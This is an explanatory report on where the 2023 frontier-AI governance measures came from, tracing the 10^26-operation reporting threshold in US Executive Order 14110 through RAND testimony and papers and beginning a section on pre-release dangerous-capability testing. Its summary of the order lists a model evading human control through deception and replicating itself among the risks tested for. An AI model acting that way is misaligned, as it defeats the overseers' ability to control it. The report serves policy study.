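# Where the AI Governance Measures of 2023 Came From

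## The measures of 2023 and how their origins can be traced

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and promises through which governments and companies try to steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Before 2023 most of it dealt with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Between July and November 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and their partners in the G7 (a group of seven large advanced economies) adopted measures aimed at the most capable AI models, regardless of how they were used. Academics, think tanks, charities and the AI companies had already drafted most of those measures in some form, along with others that were not adopted.

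Three terms recur in nearly all of these texts. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run an AI model, counted in operations, meaning single arithmetic steps. The compute of a training run is a total, which people often confuse with the speed of a cluster of chips, a rate measured in operations per second. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and those about to exceed them, so the set of models it covers keeps changing. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help someone make a weapon. Rules often use compute to decide which models to look at and evaluations to decide what to do about them, partly because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas an evaluation needs a model to test.

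### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

The San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and more than 31,000 people eventually signed it.

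On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government might consider licensing the most capable models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. On 21 July seven companies, including those three, made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and content marking.

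Congress mostly deliberated in 2023 and passed no statute on frontier models. Senator Josh Hawley issued principles for regulating AI in June, and a bipartisan group of four senators held nine "AI Insight Forums" late in the year, as the Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* recounts.

Most of the measures came in the week of 30 October. On that Monday, President Biden signed a long executive order on AI, and the G7 published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which came from a process Japan had launched that spring. On 1 and 2 November, ministers and company heads met at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute. In *AI governance on a global stage*, an analysis for the Atlantic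 Council, a Washington think tank, Lang (2023) saw in these measures a shift from governments being concerned solely with the uses of AI to also trying to govern the technology itself.

By the end of 2023 governments and companies had adopted the following:

- **A compute threshold.** Under the US order, developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- **Testing before release.** Companies promised red-teaming, in which testers attack or misuse a system on purpose to find its failures, and the order obliged developers above the threshold to share results.
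- **Responsible scaling policies.** Anthropic published the first in September, stating which safeguards it must have in place before it trains or releases more capable models.
- **AI safety institutes.** These are government bodies that test and study advanced AI, usually without power to regulate it.
- **Content marking.** Companies promised watermarks or similar signals in AI-generated material, and the order set officials to work on guidance.
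- **The G7 Hiroshima texts.** The principles and the code of conduct are both voluntary.
- **The Bletchley Declaration.** Alongside it, the summit's hosts commissioned an international scientific report on AI risk.

Licensing of frontier models, a pause, international inspection and new liability rules all had advocates in the same months, but none became policy that year.

### Policy windows, and ideas "lying around"

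Political scientists' standard account of how such bursts happen comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which he based on 247 interviews from the late 1970s. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams that run mostly independently: problems competing for attention, proposals worked out by people inside and outside government, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. Occasionally a *policy window* opens, and for a short time someone can join the three. People who spend their time and money trying to join them are called "policy entrepreneurs". In 2023 the problem was a chatbot that millions of people had tried, and the politics had changed because leaders suddenly wanted to be seen acting on it.

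Kingdon's text is most detailed on the proposals. In passages that the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces, he described a community of congressional staff, academics, budget officials and interest-group analysts who try out ideas on each other over lunch, in papers and at hearings, often for years. He called the result a "policy primeval soup". Ideas in it collide, combine and mostly fade, and what looks new is usually a recombination of older ones. He also borrowed the idea of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer" from an earlier model of organisations by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. People develop a solution because it is their job, or because they like it, and attach it to a problem when one turns up. If that is right, a proposal's age is weak evidence of whether anyone designed it for the problem it ended up solving.

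Cairney (2017), a British scholar of public policy, concluded that a policy entrepreneur must have a solution ready before a problem attracts attention, because afterwards it is too late to produce one.

Advocates more often quote the economist Milton Friedman's 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He wrote that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that when one comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He saw the job of people like him as keeping alternatives alive until the politically impossible became inevitable. He qualified this considerably in the same preface, crediting the change in opinion since the 1960s to experience (inflation, Vietnam, the failures of Russia and China) and denying that his book or any other had produced it. He also reported that of the fourteen government activities he had called unjustified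 in 1962, only the peacetime draft had ended by 1982. His record supports the weaker claim that a government in a crisis will probably reach for an existing idea, but most existing ideas will still go unused.

Kingdon's account has a different weakness in that it fits almost anything. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that scholars apply it loosely, using the same words for different concepts. After the fact, anyone can say that a measure passed because its streams joined, or failed because they did not. Kingdon also built the framework to explain how subjects get onto an agenda, which is a long way short of adoption. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, treats that gap as a separate puzzle. Licensing was on the agenda in May 2023, and an explanation of that year has to cover proposals that reached a hearing but went no further.

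### The stock of ideas before the surge

One count of the AI policy ideas in circulation comes from Abi Olvera, who worked with the research organisation Rethink Priorities. From mid-2022 until early 2023, she gathered 443 ideas for reducing catastrophic risk from AI, mostly for the United States and mostly for the next five to ten years. She took them from public reports, private correspondence, another group's database and many private Google Docs. Users could sort the ideas by expected impact or feasibility, or filter them by government agency before a meeting with that agency.

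The number somewhat overstates what the field had produced. Olvera kept some duplicates where the wording or details differed. She warned that some ideas had low or even negative expected impact, and that most ratings "were given quickly and in the absence of expertise or careful analysis". Access was by application only. The collection shows that ideas were plentiful, but a title with a "medium" rating is far from a draft that a government lawyer could use.

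*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. The review estimated that it covered at most 70 percent of the field, because much of the important work was unpublished.

*12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, a blog post Luke Muehlhauser published on 17 April 2023, is the best public record of what an informed insider thought worth doing at the time. Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk, and disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares. Two years earlier he had written that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly help, but he now offered twelve ideas, with heavy caveats. None was original to him and, to his knowledge, none was detailed enough to implement immediately, though experts had begun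 drafting details for most of them. The table compares his ideas with what the United States had done a year later.

| | Muehlhauser's idea | Taken up by April 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control exports of frontier models and restrict some remote access to them | No |
| 2 | Require security features on the most advanced chips | No |
| 3 | Track advanced chips and license large clusters of them | In part: owners had to report large clusters, without a licence |
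| 4 | Track frontier models and license their development | In part: developers had to report training, without a licence |
| 5 | Require strong information security for frontier models | In part: companies promised it, and developers had to report their protections |
| 6 | Require safety testing, some of it by an independent auditor | In part: developers had to share red-teaming results, with no duty to hire an auditor |
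| 7 | Fund particular kinds of AI safety research | In part: the National Science Foundation made grants, under a programme older than the list |
| 8 | Fund research on defensive information security | In part: a defence research agency opened a contest for AI tools that repair software flaws |
| 9 | Let companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law | No |
| 10 | Require reports of AI incidents | No general duty |
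| 11 | Clarify developers' liability for harm | No |
| 12 | Create means to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly | No |

The government adopted six of the twelve ideas on the list in part and the other six not at all. In ideas 3 to 6, Muehlhauser wanted to require permission or a binding standard, but the government settled for information and promises.

The economist Tyler Cowen sorted the list in nearly this way within days of its appearance. A reader quoted his reply beneath Lizka's (2023) copy of the list, *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Cowen could accept some of the ideas if officials applied them liberally, and he reserved judgement on numbers 3 to 6 because he could not tell how strict a standard Muehlhauser intended. He flatly opposed chip-level controls, which he likened to a surveillance society, and he opposed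 making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable. He probably opposed limits on remote access as well. The items he left open are the ones that survived in diluted form. There is no sign that anyone in government was following his advice, and more likely his views reflected what people wary of regulation would accept.

Muehlhauser left one whole category out on purpose. Global regulation was necessary, he thought, but he had yet to see a proposal for new multilateral institutions that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He preferred that the United States move first and then persuade others, as it had with its chip export controls of October 2022. The reading list *AI policy ideas*, last updated in full on 10 July 2023, has the same hole: its compiler called international agreements important and neglected, and could point to few good sources. Less than four months later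 there were two international texts and a summit. (The list does include the principles on AI that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. It files them under abstract aims. Diplomats had a shelf of their own, and people who worried about catastrophic risk were not looking at it.)

### What would show where an idea came from

Kingdon doubted that the search for origins leads anywhere. According to SuperSummary's study guide to his *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, he argued that ideas have many sources at once and that each source has an earlier one, without end. Muehlhauser's remark that none of his ideas was his own is a small example of this regress. One can still ask the narrower question of which document or person the adopters took an idea from, and there is evidence on that, though its quality is uneven.

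The easiest kind of evidence to find is an earlier dated text. It establishes that an idea was available and that the adopter did not invent it, but not that anyone in office read it. On 20 April 2023, the commenter MathiasKB wrote beneath the same forum copy of Muehlhauser's list that a handshake agreement with a few leading laboratories would achieve much the same as national legislation. Three months later, the White House announced roughly such an agreement. This does not show that the White House got the idea from the comment, since the idea was obvious and many people probably had it independently.

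Matching details are better evidence, especially when they are arbitrary. Two drafters can independently decide to regulate "very large" models, but they are less likely to independently choose the same figure, in the same unit, with the same exceptions. A round power of ten is weaker evidence, because more than one person might choose it. Mismatches can also rule out copying. Muehlhauser suggested setting the threshold for export controls at the compute that a billion dollars could then buy. The order set its reporting threshold as a number of operations, so its drafters did not copy that threshold from him, even if they had read him.

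Shared words need more care than shared numbers as evidence of a common source. The term "red-teaming" appears in both the order and the G7 principles, but it is an old cybersecurity term that, as Lang observed, people writing about AI had stretched to cover the search for almost any kind of flaw. It was in such general use that its appearance in both texts does not show where either got it. The three texts of that week also used different terms for their subject. The signatories at Bletchley wrote of "frontier" AI, the White House of "dual-use foundation models" and the G7 of "advanced AI systems". That looks more like the work of several drafting teams with similar worries than like one document passed around.

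An acknowledgement by the adopter is the most direct evidence, when there is one, but its absence proves nothing either way. Officials also have reasons to cite respectable published work and leave out the email that persuaded them. Others do this too. When Olvera had found an idea in a private Google Doc and a public report discussed something very similar, she listed the public report as the source, partly because her users would want something mainstream to cite. Anyone who traces those ideas through citations will arrive at the wrong document.

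The last kind of evidence is the movement of people into government. Someone drafts a proposal and takes a government post, and the government then adopts something like the proposal. This shows a route the idea could have taken, but doesn't establish that it took that route. The causation can also run in reverse, since a minister who has already decided to set up a testing body will naturally hire people who have written about testing.

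### Four explanations for what got through

Even a perfect trace would show only where a text came from, not why officials adopted it. There are four main possible explanations for why they did.

Preparation is the explanation that Friedman's admirers would give: governments took the proposals that someone had worked out. Muehlhauser's caveat is awkward for it. If nothing on his list was ready in April, then somebody did the detailed work in the six months before the order, with the window already open, which is just when Cairney's entrepreneur is supposed to be too late. (Unless the detailed drafts already existed in private, which the state of the published record makes hard to rule out.)

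The limits of existing legal authority may account for more. A president can order agencies to collect information and write guidance under existing statutes, but cannot create a licensing regime or rewrite liability law by executive order. That would explain why the partial adoptions in the table stop short of a licence.

On the third view, industry consent was decisive, and officials adopted what the leading companies already did or could accept. The voluntary commitments fit this view by definition. Yet Altman endorsed licensing before the Senate and no licensing requirement followed. An antitrust exemption for safety work also failed to pass, although it would have placed no burden on the companies. A company's public consent was therefore not enough, though the consent to licensing may not have been deep.

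The fourth candidate explanation is personal access, meaning that the ideas adopted came from people who knew the officials or became officials themselves. This is the hardest explanation to separate from preparation, because the same few people tended to have both the drafts and the contacts. Olvera's database, which has a filter for upcoming agency meetings, served that group.

All four explanations predict the adoption of a measure such as the reporting threshold, so we can't use its success to choose between them. Measures for which the explanations predict different outcomes are more useful. Licensing had written proposals and the support of a famous company, but it lacked a statute. The Bletchley Declaration had little basis in the catastrophic-risk literature, but it needed no statute and was not binding.

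## The computing-power threshold in the US executive order

Executive Order 14110, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), mostly instructs federal agencies, but Section 4.2 extended to private companies. That section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model", and from anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster.

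The order defined a dual-use foundation model mainly by what it can do. Such a model learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. The examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Since nobody can test a model before it exists, the order also set numbers, to hold until the Secretary wrote better ones. Under them the duty to report covered:

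- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, meaning arithmetic steps on whole numbers or on numbers with a movable decimal point;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any cluster in a single data centre with networking of over 100 gigabits per second between its machines and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

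A developer above the threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training, who held the model's weights (the trained parameters), and how it protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering. It also had to share the results of red-teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to share the results of any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to replicate itself. Cluster owners had to report the location and computing power of their machines.

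The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. For foreign customers, the order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines for a training run above 10^26 operations. Section 4.2 did not let the government forbid companies from training or releasing a model.

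### Why regulators count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) is the fullest defence of using a compute total to regulate models, even though the total does not show what a model can do. Across many models, those trained with more compute have had lower prediction error, and models with lower error have tended to be more capable. The total is easy to calculate, even before training. A company that uses less compute to avoid a threshold will usually get a weaker model, which partly serves the rule's purpose. A cloud provider can check the total without seeing the customer's code or data. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

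There are two common ways to work out the total. One starts from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

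6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 operations

Published estimates of the computing power used to train GPT-3 are around 3.14 × 10^23 operations, close to the rule of thumb's result. The order's threshold was about 320 times higher. A model with a trillion parameters would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they run. Heim and Koessler gave the example of one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its theoretical maximum. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 530,000 chip-weeks. Very few organisations could assemble that much computing power, so a government could expect to deal with a handful of companies.

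### The idea before it had a number

Measuring AI progress in computing operations became common after OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012 but proposed no rule. In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, treated compute as something a developer might have to account for. It recommended that at least one laboratory measure the compute used in a single project in great detail and report whether others could do the same.

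Lennart Heim published a series of essays on compute and its governance in 2021. The following year, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues collected data on the training runs of notable models and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, which was slower than OpenAI's figure but still a fourfold increase each year. They also described methods for estimating compute, one of which Heim and Koessler later recommended to regulators. By the end of 2022, a regulator could have found a unit of compute, data on its growth and a way to measure it, but no proposal to attach a legal duty to a particular amount.

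In March 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) came close to proposing a threshold like the order's. The paper is mostly a technical design for using AI chips to check compliance with rules or treaties. Shavit listed a duty to report large training runs to domestic regulators among the rules that such monitoring could support. He represented the size of a "large" run with a variable, H, and left the choice of a principled threshold to future research, because nobody could reliably predict at what scale a given capability would appear.

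Shavit's examples include a training run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. The figure is a projection, taken from DeepMind research, of the computation needed to train a trillion-parameter model efficiently. It seems to be the earliest number near 10^26 in the policy literature, but Shavit used it to describe a future model and did not suggest it as a legal threshold. Still, anyone estimating the size of the next large models in early 2023 could have arrived at roughly the same number.

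### From bit operations to 10^26

The number reached policymakers through the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has advised the American government on security for 75 years. Its president, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology and national security in the White House. In testimony to a Senate committee on 8 March 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny suggested tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for, but gave no figures.

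Matheny's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), testimony of 19 April to a Senate armed services subcommittee, proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. Its example thresholds were more than 1,000 AI chips, more than 10^27 "bit operations" and more than 100 billion parameters, respectively. Two days earlier, Muehlhauser had published his list of twelve ideas and warned that none was detailed enough to implement at once. He was a little too pessimistic about tracking, because Matheny's proposal, though only a single clause in a list, names a statute, the things to report and a size for each, and little else was needed to write section 4.2 of the executive order.

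An unsigned memo, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, contains the same figures with more of the reasoning. It is undated but cites work from April 2023, so it was written that month or later. It describes 10^27 bit operations as just beyond the frontier at the time and costing more than $10 million. It proposes licences for assembling a thousand or more advanced chips, for very large training runs and for releasing the resulting models. According to the memo, the part of the Defense Production Act that lets the president collect information from industry could support tracking of hardware and perhaps of training, which would be "a novel, though credible, use of the authorities". It says licensing would need another basis, such as conditions on federal funding, export controls or a new statute.

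It is not known who wrote the memo, but it resembles Matheny's testimony in more than the numbers. The memo compared its funding conditions to the Common Rule, under which institutions that take federal money must follow federal standards for research on human subjects. Matheny drew the same comparison on 22 June, when a congressman asked him about federal contracts, according to the official hearing record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Both the memo and Matheny also applied the comparison to the customers of computing providers. The analogy is unusual enough to suggest a shared source. The memo's division into hardware, creation and proliferation reappears in LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal analysis of how far the government could go without Congress.

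Matheny's written testimony for the June hearing, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), kept the figures of 1,000 chips and 100 billion parameters but replaced 10^27 bit operations with 10^26 operations. He also gave the new figure aloud at the hearing. This seems to be the first public proposal to make 10^26 operations a reporting threshold.

The two figures are nearly the same quantity in different units. A bit operation counts each arithmetic step in proportion to the length of the numbers involved, and in 2023 developers mostly trained models with 16-bit numbers:

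10^27 bit operations ÷ 16 bits per operation ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations

That figure rounds up to 10^26, the next power of ten. (The American chip export controls of October 2022 also multiplied operations by bit length, which may be where the awkward unit came from.) No known document confirms the inference that someone at RAND converted and rounded the April number. Someone could equally have chosen 10^26 independently, as the first power of ten above the estimated 2.2 × 10^25 operations used for GPT-4.

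Two weeks after the hearing, the number appeared again in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a long paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies. An appendix on definitions gave 10^26 as an example of a threshold, but stressed that this was no definite recommendation. It cited as advantages that a developer could apply such a rule in advance and that anyone who crossed the threshold could afford to comply, since the compute alone would cost nearly $100 million or more. It also suggested exempting everything below 10^26 outright, to reassure academics and small developers.

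A White House drafter could therefore have taken the number from at least two places that summer. The match alone is weak evidence of borrowing, because the number is a round power of ten. The order also combines the June number with the statute and the duty to report both clusters and training runs found in Matheny's April testimony, which is stronger evidence. Press accounts that RAND staff helped draft the order also suggest borrowing.

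The choice of 10^26 also had a political advantage, because companies had less reason to fight a threshold that applied only to future models. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, told a Senate subcommittee in September that the figure was several times the computing power used for any earlier AI system. The general threshold therefore covered no existing model on the day the president signed the order. That same month, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers above a threshold set at the level of GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, which would have covered models already in use. The choice of the higher threshold fits the view that industry consent mattered, though there is no record that the companies asked for it.

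### Six proposals and what became of them

Alstott, a RAND scientist who had also worked in the White House, testified on 19 September, less than six weeks before the order. He made six proposals, and the order addresses five of them.

| Alstott's proposal | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, keep them secure and check who is running very large computations on them | Owners report clusters of roughly 100,000 chips. No security standard. Identity rules only for foreign customers of cloud companies |
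| Developers of models above 10^26 operations must protect them from theft | Developers report what protections they have, with no minimum |
| Independent assessors review these models before, during and after training, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report the results of their own red-teaming. No independent assessor and no power to hold a model |
| A safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems they find | No equivalent |
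| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines verify their customers | A framework to encourage customer screening, backed by conditions on federal research money |
| Sellers screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for danger | The same framework covers screening of sequences, with no length stated in the order |

The order kept the least of the third proposal. Alstott compared his proposed review to that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can block a rocket launch. Section 4.2 of the order required companies to send the government their test results, but it did not stop them from releasing a model that the tests showed could help build a biological weapon.

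Limited legal authority explains much of the order's weaker approach to AI, but that approach was also partly a choice. The memo was right that the Defense Production Act could plausibly get the government information, and that a licensing requirement would need more authority. But the president could also use a stronger tool, conditions on federal money, and the order did so for synthetic genetic material. Within 180 days of the new screening framework, agencies that fund life-science research had to make their grantees buy such material only from suppliers that follow the framework. The memo and Matheny had both described a similar condition for AI, through federal contracts with computing providers, but the order does not include one. This may be because changing the contracts would have taken at least two years, by the memo's estimate.

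### What the numbers meant in chips and days

The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, to reach. Each H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the figure that Shavit used. A cluster of 100,000 is a hundred times the size of the one in Matheny's testimony and ten times the size of the one in Alstott's, so whoever set the threshold either did not copy it from RAND or changed it substantially. The order did not specify a number format. H100s are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 would be enough on that basis.

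Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumed that they achieve 40 percent of their peak speed. He calculated that 10^26 operations would then take 34.7 million H100-hours with 8-bit numbers. The table extends his method to two sizes of cluster and to 16-bit numbers.

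| Time to perform 10^26 operations at 40 percent of peak | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 289 days | 29 days |
| 8-bit numbers | 145 days | 14 days |

A company could therefore train a reportable model in under five months on a cluster a tenth of the size that it would have to report. The two rules overlapped less than they seem to. At its theoretical peak, a cluster at the threshold performs 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days, so the drafters may simply have asked what hardware could finish such a run in a week or two. (April's figures fitted together worse. A thousand H100s would have needed about five years to perform 10^27 bit operations.)

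At $2 per chip-hour, Clark's run costs $69 million. He added 50% for failures and restarts, for a total of $104 million, close to the figure in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

### Objections to the threshold

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) called the order's number arbitrary and argued that the number of operations is too simple a proxy for risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added that better data, better architectures and other improvements raise a model's capability without more compute. Heim and Koessler agreed that compute is a crude proxy, but argued that a threshold should serve only as a first filter, with evaluations used to decide which safeguards a model needs. The order mostly used its threshold this way, since a developer that crossed it only had to report. The objection is much stronger against a licence that depends on compute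 alone.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because developers need less compute for the same capability as algorithms improve. If the amount halved every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in late 2026, well below the threshold. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested a threshold that falls by formula as new models score better on standard tests. Heim and Koessler also gave reasons to raise it: models just above the threshold may prove harmless, and cheaper computing brings smaller companies within its reach. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to update the conditions "as needed on a regular basis", which is a reasonable solution if the department actually does so.

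Computation after the main training run has been a harder problem. Developers fine-tune a finished model, or train it further by rewarding good answers, and Heim and Koessler cited estimates that such techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They still advised counting only the main run, because fine-tuning usually used about 1 percent as much compute and companies repeat it too often to keep measuring it. That advice was sensible in May 2024 but is much weaker now. Later that year OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and by 2025 xAI was reporting that it had used about as much compute on this kind of training for its Grok 4 model as on the main run.

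Reasoning models also use far more compute each time they answer, which a total for training compute doesn't include. The know-your-customer proposal of October 2023 had expressly left that issue open. A later revision of *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for hard limits on AI, gives an example of a stricter count. It adds fine-tuning to the original total, and if a small model learned from a larger model's output, it also counts the larger model's training toward the small model's total. The revision separately limits how fast a model may run.

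Some models below the general threshold are dangerous anyway. The order tried to catch some of them with a lower threshold for biological data, set at a thousandth of the general one. That could not catch a general model that someone downloads and adapts for a harmful purpose at little cost. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested minimal rules on openly releasing models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the threshold. Shavit argued that enforcing rules on small-scale training would mean policing people's own computers, which he thought plainly unacceptable. Heim and Koessler thought other laws should deal with narrow, low-compute systems. None of these responses removes the risk. Together they imply that a compute threshold suits only the part of the problem that involves few actors and large, visible machines.

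The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, objected that the order used the Defense Production Act far outside its purpose, because earlier presidents had used the law for tangible problems of supply and production. Defenders could reply that the act's information-gathering power extends to protecting critical infrastructure and that the order asked companies only for information. But even the memo that recommended this use had called it novel. The order ended before any court ruled on whether this use was lawful.

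### The proposed rule, the revocation and Europe's lower line

The 90 days ran out on 28 January 2024. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo confirmed shortly before then that companies would have to report, but did not say when the requirement would start or how the government would use the information. Her department ran a pilot survey of developers that year, and in September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports. The draft kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, and raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second.

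The department never finished the rule. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. Four weeks later xAI released Grok 3, one of the first models that outside researchers estimated to be clearly above the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

The European Union had meanwhile set a lower threshold by statute. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses "systemic risk". Under the act's recitals, that total includes computation used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. According to Heim and Koessler, the provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties go beyond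 those in the American order, which had mostly required information. They began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the US one, so it covers more companies. Clark estimated that reaching 10^25 operations costs about $10 million, and many companies had already spent that much on a training run. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than thirty models trained with over 10^25 operations.

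A precise count for 2026 is hard to give because, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* observed, most well-known commercial developers do not disclose their compute, but the trend allows a rough estimate. If GPT-4 used 2.2 × 10^25 operations and the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, a leading run three years later would use about 1.4 × 10^27, which is 14 times the old American threshold and 140 times the European one. On this extrapolation, the newest models of every leading developer exceed both thresholds, and the 10^25 threshold now covers many models well behind the frontier.

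The US threshold of 10^26 operations is still in use, although Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York both use it in their laws on frontier developers, while the federal government has since turned to a classified capability threshold in Executive Order 14409. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) observed that 10^26 "has emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny".

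## Testing models for dangerous capabilities before release

A compute threshold identifies the models a regulator should examine. A dangerous-capability evaluation then tests whether a model could help cause a particular harm, such as a break-in to a hospital's network. Testers cannot responsibly attempt the harm itself, so they choose tasks that represent the steps towards it, such as breaking into practice systems with planted flaws. They give the model the tools an attacker would have, such as a command line and a web browser, and try many prompts to get its best performance. The score is often the share of tasks the model completes. Someone then uses it to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards, restrict who can use it or hold it back.

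Testing only measures a model's dangerous capabilities unless someone decides what should follow from a bad result. The people who drafted the policies of 2023 wrote a good deal about testing but very little about that decision.

### Red teams, auditors and GPT-2

People were testing software for faults before release long before the worry about catastrophic ones. American planners in the Cold War had "red teams" play the Soviet side in exercises, and computer-security firms later used the name for teams that break into a client's systems at its request. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended in 2020 that AI developers run such exercises too and share what they learned. On 4 May 2023 the White House announced a similar exercise, in which several AI companies would let people attack their models at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. More than 2,000 people took part that August.

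Algorithmic auditing grew out of research on discrimination, such as the finding that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) drew on practices from industries such as aerospace and finance to design an audit for a company's own staff to carry out before launch. Its five stages were scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. They accepted that an audit might lead the company to abandon the product, so their method already tied testing to a decision about release. But it suits systems with a known use and an identifiable group of affected people, which general-purpose models lack.

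OpenAI contributed the idea of withholding a model because people might misuse it. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing prose, and released only a version less than a tenth of the full size. It released larger versions in stages until November while outside researchers studied them. In a Cornell University study, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for a version about a quarter of the size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda. OpenAI had no particular score in mind that would have stopped the release, and it still released the full model after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

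Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a charity, in 2021. In 2022, ARC started an evaluations project under Beth Barnes. Her team was more interested in what a model might do on its own than in what people might do with it. The project later became a separate organisation, METR.

### The test of GPT-4

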